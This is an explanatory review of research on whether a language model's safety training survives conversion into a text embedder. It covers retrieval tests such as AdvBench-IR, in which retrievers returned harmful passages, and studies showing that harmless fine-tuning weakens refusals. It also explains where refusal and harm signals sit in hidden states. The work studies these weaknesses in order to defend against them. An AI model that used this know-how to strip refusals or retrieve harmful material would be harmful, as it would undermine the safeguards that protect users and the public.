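# Does a language model's safety training survive when the model is used as a text embedder?

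## Text embedders, refusals, and three meanings of "survive"

A text embedder is a model that turns a piece of text, such as a search query or a whole page, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so software can search, sort and group texts by comparing the numbers. Developers now often build embedders from large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Many of those models have already had safety training, which makes them refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. An embedder doesn't refuse requests, because it produces no text, but the earlier safety training might still affect its embeddings. A small literature, much of it from one group at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, examines whether it does. The answer depends partly on what it means for safety training to "survive".

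### Searching by angle

Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a typical current embedder: a Google model that outputs 768 numbers for each text. One can read such a list as the coordinates of an arrow, or vector, in a space of 768 dimensions. To compare two texts, the software computes the cosine similarity of their vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

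The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, a query at (3, 1) has a similarity of 0 with a passage at (−1, 3), 0.6 with a passage at (1, 3) and 1 with a passage at (6, 2), even though that passage's vector is twice as long as the query's.

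Retrieval uses this measure to search a collection of text. The operator embeds every passage in the collection once and stores the vectors. The embedder then turns each query into a vector, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to it, say the top five. An embedder used this way is called a retriever.

Only the order of the similarities matters for such a search. Their absolute size means little and isn't comparable across embedders. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that randomly paired prompts had an average similarity of 0.09 in one embedder and 0.72 in another. A plain search of this kind also always returns something, because every query gets a vector and every vector has nearest neighbours. It has no equivalent of a refusal unless the operator adds a cut-off or a filter.

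The passages are often passed to a second model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives them in its prompt along with the user's question and writes an answer from them. This is one reason the retriever's behaviour matters even when the chatbot writing the answer is well behaved. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) found in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* that safety-trained chat models gave more harmful answers when their prompts contained harmful passages.

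### Turning a text generator into an embedder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using information from other tokens. The updated vectors are called hidden states. To generate text, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token, appends that token to the text, and repeats. In most such models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, which is called causal attention.

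An embedder needs one vector per text, not one per token, so the developer has to condense the tokens' hidden states into a single vector, a step called pooling. Mean pooling, which EmbeddingGemma 2 uses, averages the hidden states of all tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. A variant appends a special end-of-text token and keeps its hidden state. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant for a family of embedders from Alibaba. It isn't settled which method works best. In tests on clustering without further training, *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports worse results for the appended token than for the plain last token.

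Pooling alone gives poor embeddings. As *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes, the last token's hidden state in an unmodified model leans towards predicting the next token and away from capturing what the text means. Developers therefore usually adjust the model's weights as well, and according to *Text2Token* (2025) the dominant way to do so is still contrastive training. It pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a query $q$, a matching passage $d^+$ and a set of non-matching passages $d_i$, the basic form of the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

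$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d_i)/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when the query lies much closer to its match than to anything else. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Zhang and colleagues add terms that push apart unrelated queries and unrelated documents.

*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the adjustment matters, using a recipe that later safety work builds on. The recipe starts from a chat model and lets every token draw on the whole text, including later tokens. It then trains the model to fill in masked words, so that the model learns to use the new connections. Next, a contrastive step runs each sentence through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and trains the two resulting vectors to agree. On the retrieval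 part of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 15.2. Letting tokens draw on later ones without any training cut this to 3.9. The masked-word training raised it to 24.8, and the contrastive step raised it to 39.2. Making a usable retriever therefore took real changes to a model that someone else had trained to refuse.

The contrastive loss has no term for harm, so it treats requests that a chatbot would refuse like any others. When the training data pairs questions with passages that answer them, the model learns to place a request near text that fulfils it. Nothing in this procedure works to preserve refusals, but that doesn't show that the training erases anything. The sentences in the LLM2Vec recipe, for example, came from Wikipedia, which has little to do with refusals either way.

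Embedders like these are widely used in 2026. Google adapted EmbeddingGemma 2 from a pretrained Gemma 4 model. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a larger embedder based on Google's Gemini and listed RAG and semantic search among its uses. That embedder became generally available on 22 April (Google, *Gemini Embedding 2 is now generally available*, 2026). The Qwen3 embedders date from 2025, but others still build on them. For example, *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a project for Persian-language search, keeps their architecture.

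### What safety training trains

A language model first learns to predict the next token from a large amount of text. At that stage it will continue a request for a fraud tutorial much as it continues anything else. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, typically with an apology, a statement that it can't help, and perhaps a reason. It acts on generated text by making the tokens of a refusal likely, and those of a helpful answer unlikely, after certain prompts.

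An embedder processes the prompt, computes hidden states and outputs a vector without generating any tokens, so the behaviour that safety training shaped never takes place. Some trace of the training in the hidden states could still carry over to the vector, provided that pooling and contrastive training preserve it.

Not every backbone (the language model from which a developer builds an embedder) has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Alibaba released Qwen3 in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained to follow requests. An embedder built from a base model may have little safety training to lose. The same may be true of some instruct models. Three of the four backbones in the LLM2Vec paper were chat or instruct models, but BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy class one of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as unaligned and used it to write the harmful passages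 for their retrieval test.

### Embedding the question or embedding the answer

So far, an embedding has represented the input text. *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an embedding that represents the reply the model would give. It calls the two kinds "input-centric" and "output-centric"; plainer names are input embedding and response embedding.

Suppose a query asks where polar bears live. An input embedding represents the content of the question, such as polar bears and places. A response embedding represents the content of the answer, such as the Arctic, ice and snow, and parts of Canada, Greenland and Russia. The response embedding can be more useful for search, because collections mostly hold answers, and a good passage may share few words with the question.

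Suppose the query asks for a tutorial on committing fraud. The input embedding represents the request, including its topic and aim. If the backbone would refuse, the response embedding represents the refusal. This is one way a learned refusal could carry over into an embedder that generates no text.

The literal version of that route is to have the model write out its answer and then embed the text, as HyDE has done since 2023. LLM2Vec-Gen skips the writing. It trains a few added tokens to hold the content of the answer and leaves the weights of the model itself, the backbone, frozen. With either method, the vector can represent a refusal only if the backbone would actually refuse, and models differ on this. BehnamGhader and colleagues show two models' replies to a request for a monologue in favour of forcing employees over 65 to retire. Llama-3.1-8B declined, while Qwen-3-8B distanced itself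 from the idea and then wrote the monologue. A faithful response embedding of that request would therefore encode a refusal for Llama and an argument for mandatory retirement for Qwen.

### What would have to survive

"Safety training survives the conversion" can mean at least three things:

- Refusal in text: the converted model still refuses harmful requests when it generates text.
- Refusal in the vector: the embedding of a harmful query represents a refusal.
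- Safer search: a search with that embedding returns less harmful material.

Evidence that safety training survives in one of these senses doesn't show that it survives in the next. Suppose a chat model reliably refuses, and we build an embedding from it, without changing its weights, by averaging the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. The model still refuses in chat, but the embedding is an average of the query's token vectors, computed before any of the processing that leads to a refusal. Practical embedders pool much later hidden states, which may well contain signs of a coming refusal, but confirming this requires examining those states as well as the chat behaviour.

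For some embedders, there is little point in testing whether refusal in text survives. The LLM2Vec recipe removes causal attention, which the LLM2Vec paper describes as necessary for generating text, so the finished embedder can no longer be tested as an ordinary chatbot. When the backbone is frozen, refusal in text survives trivially, because the original model is unchanged.

A vector can also register harm without encoding refusal. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 change a few words in harmful prompts to make them harmless, and measured how close each original stayed to its nearest harmless variant in eleven embedders. An LLM2Vec conversion of Mistral-7B kept them furthest apart. Most of the embedders did badly where only the context differed, for example placing stealing a car in a video game close to stealing a car. An embedder can separate such prompts by representing their meaning well,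 without any refusal. If anything, an embedder that is good at this is more likely to match a harmful query with the harmful passage that answers it.

Even a vector that represents a refusal may not make the search safer, because refusals tend to mention the thing being refused. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for fraud and the second for law and prohibition. The input embedding of the fraud request sits at (1, 0), and so does a fraud tutorial in the collection. The response embedding, a refusal that mentions fraud, sits at (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the tutorial is 0.8 instead of 1. If everything else in the collection is about polar bears, with a similarity near 0, the tutorial still ranks first. If the collection also contains an article on fraud law at (0.6, 0.8), the refusal is closer to that, at 0.96, and the tutorial falls to second place, but a system that returns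 five passages will still return it. The effect of the refusal therefore depends on what else is in the collection. The largest Qwen-3 version of LLM2Vec-Gen shows that refusal vectors can also fail to prevent harmful retrieval in practice. Its vectors decode into refusals in the harmful examples that BehnamGhader and colleagues print, yet for 45% of the harmful queries in their test, the matching harmful passage was still among the top five results.

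A failure to find harmful passages also doesn't show that safety training survived. An embedder that assigned vectors at random would rarely find the right passage, harmful or not. A less extreme example is DPR, which found matching harmful passages least often of the six retrievers that BehnamGhader and colleagues tested. DPR is an older system that isn't built on a large language model, so it had no learned refusals to carry over. It was also worse than all four retrievers built on large language models at finding passages for ordinary trivia questions.

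## Retrieval tests on models converted in the usual way

A simple way to check whether an embedder keeps any of its backbone's safety training is to send it harmful requests and see what it returns. BehnamGhader and colleagues did this in March 2025 with a test called AdvBench-IR, in a paper later published in the Findings of the ACL conference. They tested six retrievers, two of which had safety-trained backbones, and found that little of the safety training carried over to search. The results clearly support this in one sense, because those two retrievers returned harmful passages for nearly every harmful request. It is harder to say how much the safety training changed their behaviour, because the test compares them only with retrievers that differ from them in many other ways.

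### How AdvBench-IR works

The 520 queries come from AdvBench, a 2023 list of harmful requests from research on attacks that get chatbots to comply. In the published version of the paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues sort them into five categories: illegal activities (36%), cybercrime (32%), misinformation (about 13%), harassment (about 13%), and chemical and biological weapons or drugs (6%, or only 32 queries).

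Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with each query by writing a short Wikipedia-style document. The researchers used Llama Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check that the documents were harmful. The documents average 295 tokens, and splitting them into chunks of at most 100 tokens gave 1,796 harmful passages, or three to four per query. The rest of the collection is passages from a December 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia, which the researchers treated as benign.

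The main score is top-k accuracy, the share of queries with a correct passage among the first k results. On AdvBench-IR, a passage is correct if Mistral wrote it for that query. A lower score on this benchmark is supposed to mean a safer retriever. A second, looser score is the share of queries with any harmful passage among the first k results, even one written for a different query.

To measure ordinary search skill, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the same retrievers on two standard sets of harmless questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. In these tests, any passage that contains the reference answer counts as correct. The test of harmful queries, AdvBench-IR, uses a different criterion, so a retriever that gets 61% on it and 51% on NaturalQuestions isn't necessarily better at harmful searches than at harmless ones. One can still compare different retrievers on the same test.

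Two of the six retrievers, DPR and Contriever, aren't based on large language models. The other four, LLM2Vec, NV-Embed, Promptriever and BGE-en-icl, are. LLM2Vec and Promptriever both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model from Meta. The LLM2Vec version in this test is stronger than the Wikipedia-trained version described earlier because its contrastive step used labelled pairs of queries and matching documents.

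### Results for the six retrievers

Each cell gives the top-1 and top-5 results, in per cent.

| Retriever | Safety-trained backbone | AdvBench-IR | Any harmful passage | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | no | 15.96 / 34.42 | 43.08 / 73.08 | 44.52 / 66.54 | 53.12 / 69.99 |
| Contriever | no | 50.19 / 71.92 | 90.77 / 96.54 | 40.58 / 66.51 | 53.09 / 73.14 |
| LLM2Vec | yes | 61.35 / 81.92 | 99.04 / 99.42 | 50.91 / 75.87 | 66.62 / 81.10 |
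| NV-Embed | no | 59.04 / 78.46 | 97.50 / 99.23 | 59.61 / 78.84 | 72.29 / 82.28 |
| Promptriever | yes | 49.23 / 78.08 | 99.42 / 99.81 | 50.22 / 73.85 | 66.83 / 80.24 |
| BGE-en-icl | no | 52.69 / 78.46 | 93.85 / 98.46 | 62.66 / 80.66 | 74.65 / 83.70 |

All four retrievers based on large language models found a matching harmful passage in the top five results for at least 78% of the queries. LLM2Vec had the highest scores of all, even though it was built on a safety-trained model.

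The looser score shows that when LLM2Vec and Promptriever failed to rank the passage written for the query first, they nearly always returned another harmful passage instead. LLM2Vec ranked the matching passage first in 319 of 520 cases, a harmful passage written for some other query in 196, and a Wikipedia passage in 5. For Promptriever, the numbers are 256, 261 and 3.

Many of those misses may have been good answers, because AdvBench is repetitive (24 of its queries concern bombs, for example) and a passage written for one query can easily suit another. For a strong retriever, the top-1 score therefore largely measures how well it distinguishes between similar harmful passages. This explains why Promptriever can look safer than Contriever at top-1, where it scored 49% to Contriever's 50%, but much less safe further down the list. Promptriever found a matching passage in the first 20 results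 for 93% of queries and in the first 100 for 99%, both the highest of the six.

With LLM2Vec and Promptriever, harmful queries almost never brought encyclopedia articles about law, crime or safety to the top of the search results. One might expect such articles there at least some of the time if the embedding of a harmful query represented a refusal.

### Did the safety training make any difference?

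The claim that little safety training transfers to the embedder rests on comparing LLM2Vec and Promptriever, which have safety-trained backbones, with NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, whose backbones BehnamGhader and colleagues don't count as safety-trained. The two pairs score about the same on AdvBench-IR. The first averages 55.3% at top-1 and 80.0% at top-5, and the second averages 55.9% and 78.5%.

The comparison looks slightly worse for the two safety-trained models given their weaker retrieval on harmless questions. Both trail NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl by roughly 9 to 12 points at top-1 on NaturalQuestions. If safety training had also reduced harmful retrieval, they should have trailed by at least as much on AdvBench-IR. But on average, they scored less than a point lower there at top-1 and slightly higher at top-5.

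The results by category don't show a safety effect either. Chatbots tend to refuse weapons requests firmly, so an effect could plausibly appear there. But top-1 scores on the 32 chemical and biological queries varied as much between models with the same backbone, with 9 for Promptriever and 16 for LLM2Vec, and BGE-en-icl, whose backbone isn't safety-trained, scored only 8. On misinformation, the difference is the opposite of what a safety effect would produce. LLM2Vec and Promptriever found matching passages within the top five for 72% and 77% of the queries, compared with 61% for both NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl.

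These results don't isolate the effect of safety training, however, because the four retrievers also differ in backbone, training data and training method, any of which could hide a safety effect or be mistaken for one. For example, the top-1 scores of LLM2Vec and Promptriever are within a point of each other on both sets of harmless questions but 12 points apart on AdvBench-IR. Safety training can't explain that gap, because both retrievers started from the same safety-trained model. If differences in training data and method can move the score by 12 points, a safety effect of five or even ten points could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two retrievers with two others. Sampling error adds about two points of uncertainty to a score near 60%.

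The table is good evidence that safety training doesn't have a strong effect on retrieval, though only weak evidence against a modest effect. These two retrievers returned harmful text for over 99% of queries, so a backbone's refusals clearly didn't stop them. But retrievers built with the same recipes from a model without safety training might have scored somewhat higher on AdvBench-IR.

Testing a matched pair of embedders on AdvBench-IR would settle this. The pair would be two versions of the same model, one trained to refuse and one not, converted with the same data and settings. A base model and its instruct version come close, although instruct training changes much more than refusals. The experiment looks feasible because Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Promptriever*, trained their retriever first on Llama 2 and then on several other backbones. No one seems to have published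 AdvBench-IR results for a matched pair.

Weller and colleagues designed Promptriever to keep one of a chat model's abilities, the ability to follow instructions. They say a language model loses this ability during standard retrieval training, so they added instructions to about 490,000 search queries to narrow what counts as relevant, such as asking only for films from before 2022. They also added passages that fit the query but violate the instruction, so the retriever had to use the instruction to do well in training. Without those passages, it learned to ignore the instructions.

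This training made Promptriever better at following instructions. It scored 11.2 on a scale where 0 means that instructions have no effect and 100 means that the retriever follows them perfectly, while a comparable retriever with the same backbone and ordinary training scored −3.1. The training rewarded following instructions but not rejecting harmful requests. Promptriever's AdvBench-IR results suggest that preserving a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't also preserve its ability to reject harmful requests.

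### Retrieval skill and harmful retrieval

BehnamGhader and colleagues instead attribute the high scores to general retrieval ability, which helps a model find harmful text as well as harmless text. They report that performance on the harmless questions correlates strongly with performance on AdvBench-IR, and that all four retrievers based on large language models beat DPR and Contriever on both.

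This claim is mostly right, but the six retrievers alone don't support it that firmly. At top-1, Contriever beats Promptriever on AdvBench-IR. The correlation between top-1 scores on AdvBench-IR and NaturalQuestions is 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and much of it comes from DPR's very low score on AdvBench-IR. Among the four retrievers based on large language models, the correlation is about zero. The top-5 scores fit the claim better, with correlations of 0.68 for NaturalQuestions and 0.83 for TriviaQA, but six retrievers are too few to establish much.

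The LLM2Vec-Gen paper provided better evidence a year later. BehnamGhader and colleagues needed ordinary input embedders to compare with their response embedder, so they applied the LLM2Vec recipe to four sizes of Qwen-3, this time without labelled pairs. The comparison is much cleaner because these embedders come from one model family and one recipe.

| Backbone of the LLM2Vec embedder | AdvBench-IR, top-5 | Retrieval part of MTEB | BRIGHT |
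|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 31.5 | – | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 46.7 | 34.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 50.8 | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 54.2 | 42.7 | 14.9 |

Harmful retrieval rises with each increase in model size, and so does ordinary retrieval on MTEB for the three sizes with a score. The score on BRIGHT, which tests searches that require reasoning about which documents are relevant, falls slightly from the 4B to the 8B version while harmful retrieval keeps rising. That might be because AdvBench-IR requires little reasoning, since its passages do exactly what the queries ask for.

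This is expected when the training loss has no term for harm. Finding a tutorial takes the same skill whether it is about baking or fraud, so training that makes a model better at finding one will usually make it better at finding the other.

The 0.6B version has by far the lowest harmful score in the table, but it also does worst on BRIGHT. As with DPR, weak retrieval is a more likely explanation for the low score than safety. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) warns of the same problem in tests of whole RAG systems. Convincing evidence of a safety effect would be a drop in harmful retrieval at the same level of ordinary retrieval.

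The scores in the two tables aren't directly comparable. LLM2Vec's 81.9% in the 2025 test and the largest Qwen-3 version's 54.2% come from different backbones, and only the first model was trained on labelled pairs. Training on labelled pairs raises the Qwen-3-8B version's score for ordinary search, measured by MTEB retrieval, from 42.7 to 55.2. It may well raise harmful retrieval too, but BehnamGhader and colleagues don't report an AdvBench-IR score for the version trained this way.

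The two papers also describe the collection differently. In the 2025 paper, the 1,796 passages are all harmful, and the Wikipedia passages are additional. The 2026 paper gives 1,796 as the size of the whole collection, including both harmful and benign passages, though this may just be a loose description. If the later test did use a smaller collection, the matching passages should have been easier to find, so the difference wouldn't explain the lower scores.

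### The trouble with machine-written passages

The main limitation that BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge is that they used a language model to write the harmful passages, because real harmful text is hard to collect. Earlier work suggests that language models favour text they wrote themselves, and retrievers may similarly favour machine-written text over text by people. The harmful passages in AdvBench-IR are machine-written and the benign ones come from Wikipedia, so such a preference would look like a preference for harmful content.

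The form of the passages makes this problem worse. Many AdvBench queries ask for a tutorial, a guide or a set of instructions. Mistral's documents all proceed in steps, while Wikipedia articles are mostly descriptive. A retriever could therefore rank the harmful passages above Wikipedia just because they are the only how-to guides available. Machine-written guides on harmless subjects would help to tell these explanations apart, but the collection doesn't contain any.

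The passages also share a lot of wording with the queries, because Mistral was given the query when it wrote them. In one printed example, the document's title is identical to the query. People searching for real documents often use different words from the author's. The test also has no plain keyword search as a baseline to show how well retrieval works from shared wording alone.

The prompt told Mistral not to refuse or use words such as "legal", "ethical" and "sorry", so the harmful passages contain unusually little of the vocabulary typical of refusals. A real web page about a dangerous subject might include warnings or mention the law. An embedder modified for safety by shifting harmful queries towards the language of refusals could therefore do well on AdvBench-IR and still retrieve such a page.

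Another problem is that the benign half of the collection probably contains some harmful answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer, and collected 987 on topics including explosives, cyber-attacks and fraud. Wikipedia's size and text were different in 2018, but it probably contained such answers then too. AdvBench-IR counts a Wikipedia passage retrieved for a harmful query as a safe result, even if the passage contains dangerous information.

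Even with these flaws, the tests show that LLM2Vec and Promptriever returned harmful passages and that the backbone's safety training did not visibly prevent this. The retrievers may have favored Mistral's passages partly because they were guides or machine-written, but the passages were still harmful. The flaws make it hard to predict from the exact percentages how these retrievers would perform on a real collection, where harmful passages might be rarer, less explicit and less closely matched to the request.

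### Later tests

In the 2025 paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues also ran two other experiments on what a user can do with such a retriever. In one, they found that Promptriever, given detailed instructions, can pick out specific harmful passages from others on the same subject. The other, mentioned earlier, tested chat models whose prompts contained harmful passages.

Most later work studies what the chat model does with the passages it is given and leaves out the retriever. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five open chat models harmful questions along with documents chosen in advance. All five produced unsafe replies most often when one of the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that LLM2Vec and Promptriever started from, correctly answered 6% of the harmful questions without documents and 41% with a document that contained the answer. It correctly answered 4%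 with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and almost none with unrelated documents.

That result is relevant to retrievers, although the test didn't use one. Llama got little help answering harmful questions from documents that were merely on the right topic, but a great deal from the right document. An embedder that shifted harmful queries just enough to return related but harmless articles would therefore meaningfully reduce the harmful help available from a system that paired it with Llama. LLM2Vec and Promptriever did not do this on AdvBench-IR.

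*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) also leaves out the search step. It examines agents that fetch web pages, and keeps each page's address and content fixed so that search ranking can't affect the outcome. This is a sensible way to study the agent, but it doesn't test which pages an embedder would have picked.

Other studies test retrievers for different weaknesses. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) examines the effects of planting misleading passages in the collection or changing the wording of a query. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), attackers insert arbitrary sentences into relevant passages, or words from a query into arbitrary passages, and the resulting text can reach the top of the search results. The threat in these studies is a person who tampers with the collection or the query, whereas in AdvBench-IR the retriever works as intended and the threat is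 the person searching.

The four Qwen-3 conversions therefore seem to be the only later public AdvBench-IR results for ordinary input embedders, and they come from the same research group as the original test. These limited results agree with the original ones. None of the four models reliably avoids harmful passages, and the bigger ones find more. Apparently no scores have been published for the embedders that developers are adopting in 2026, such as Gemini Embedding 2 and EmbeddingGemma 2, or for the widely used Qwen3 Embedding models. Based on the pattern so far, these models will probably find harmful passages at least as well as the 2025 retrievers, unless their developers took specific steps to prevent it.

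## What fine-tuning and hidden-state studies say about refusals

The AdvBench-IR results show that a safety-trained backbone does little to stop a retriever from returning harmful passages, but they don't show why. Converting the model into an embedder might damage whatever produces its refusals, or the refusals might come from a part of the computation that the embedding doesn't use. Research on chat models bears on both explanations, but most of these studies don't involve an embedder, so any conclusion about embedders drawn from chat models below is an inference.

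### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Converting a chat model into an embedder is a kind of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

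Later work has found larger effects in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The versions of LLM2Vec and Promptriever in the AdvBench-IR test were built on the same Llama model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports compliance rates of up to 87% in models that take spoken input.

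The Llama figure probably exaggerates what careful fine-tuning would do. The same training cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Qi and colleagues had already found that more aggressive training settings generally weaken refusals more.

But general damage can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 100 examples, the LoRA version of Llama complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, less than before training. After 5,000 examples it complied with 44.8%, even though its MMLU score was still 65.3%.

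Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues argue that it still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer controls the output. At each layer of a model with extra safety training, they estimated how strongly it leaned towards refusing just before the first word of its answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. In their tests, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. This suggests that the model hadn't lost much of what it needs to refuse.

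Another of their experiments is less convincing. They copied the original model's final-layer hidden state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the change. However, a model chooses its next word directly from that hidden state, so copying it would restore almost any lost behaviour, whichever layers caused the loss.

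Other studies point to earlier layers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds the strongest damage in the middle-to-late layers, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal behaviour in mid-network blocks and in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. These findings may be compatible, since fine-tuning could break a refusal later in the network than where the model computes it. The location matters for embedders because many pool the final layer, so a signal that survives only in the middle of the network might not reach the embedding.

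### Would training for embeddings do the same?

No published study seems to measure refusals after contrastive training for embeddings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) comes closest in method, but it uses contrastive training to stop chat models from refusing harmless prompts, not to build an embedder.

The amount of training is one reason to expect damage to refusals. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, trained each of their embedders on 1.6 million examples, hundreds of times more than the 5,000 at which LoRA stopped protecting Llama's refusals. They note that many developers use LoRA for embedders, but it won't preserve refusals if contrastive training weakens them at anything like the rate that fine-tuning on Alpaca does.

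Fine-tuning on Alpaca, however, trains a model to begin a helpful answer to every request, which directly strengthens the compliant words that compete with a refusal. Contrastive training doesn't reward any wording, because the model writes nothing. It could disrupt the balance between refusing and complying or leave it roughly unchanged, and results from Alpaca can't settle which.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether safety training survives in an embedder that keeps causal attention. Chan and colleagues describe the usual conversion as removing the output layer that turns hidden states into words. Researchers could put that layer back and check whether the model refuses harmful requests. If the text came out garbled, they could still compare the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests before and after the conversion.

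### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Comparing hidden states in this way requires knowing how a model represents refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's words and mark where the model's turn begins. The study compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Both positions can draw on the whole request.

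At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. These two averages can't distinguish harm from refusal, because in both groups the two go together. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, which include harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. For each such request, with hidden state $h$, they computed

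$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is one of the two averages. A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

At the last token of the request, the score mostly depended on whether the request was harmful. On average, harmful requests scored above zero even when the model answered them, and harmless requests scored below zero even when it refused them. At the last token of the template, the score depended instead on whether the model refused. So these models seem to represent harm by the end of the request, and refusal mainly at the start of their own turn.

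Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for each signal, harmfulness and refusal. In Llama2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions affect the model differently. They asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Shifting the request's hidden states in the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers to "Certainly", while a shift in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers also applied the refusal direction to the template tokens, after finding that it had little effect when applied to the request alone. "No" is also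 a refusal-like word. Still, the different results are hard to explain if harmfulness and refusal are the same signal.

The harm signal also seems more robust than the refusal signal. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests, the harmfulness score at the end of the request hardly changed. The study of audio models likewise concludes that fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left harm detection intact.

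The score does not reliably detect every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from it and tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The versions based on Llama3 and Qwen2 caught only 32% and 34% of the unsafe messages, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect them. The score seems to work best on the kinds of harm that went into the averages. They call their work an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ.

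### Where an embedder takes its vector from

If these findings carry over to embedders, a vector can encode that a request is harmful without encoding a refusal. If a developer pools the last token and doesn't use the chat template, the vector comes from the end of the query, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states mainly encode harmfulness. Mean pooling over the query's tokens would also leave out the template. Much of the refusal could therefore be missing from the vector even before contrastive training. That might explain the poor transfer in the 2025 retrieval tests, even if the conversion did no damage.

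The separation isn't complete. Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, the same list that supplied the AdvBench-IR queries. The models refused 96% to 100% of the requests with the closing template tokens. Without those tokens, Llama2 still refused 85%, Qwen2 81% and Llama3 59%. Much of what leads to a refusal must therefore be available by the end of the request, and an embedder might pick some of it up. Conversions that let every token attend to later ones could also move the signals to other positions.

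*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also finds a strong safety signal at the template. It takes the tokens that normally open the model's turn and inserts them partway through an answer. The hidden states at these tokens separate harmful text from harmless text much more clearly than those at the answer's own tokens. The paper describes this signal as the model's assessment of safety, but it could equally be the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues located at the template, since chat models usually refuse what they recognize as harmful.

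A harm signal in the vector wouldn't make a search safer by itself, and might help match harmful queries with harmful passages. An operator could use the signal to make searches safer by training a small classifier on the query vectors and blocking the requests it flags. That would be a new filter that doesn't rely on the backbone's refusals.

### The opening words of a refusal

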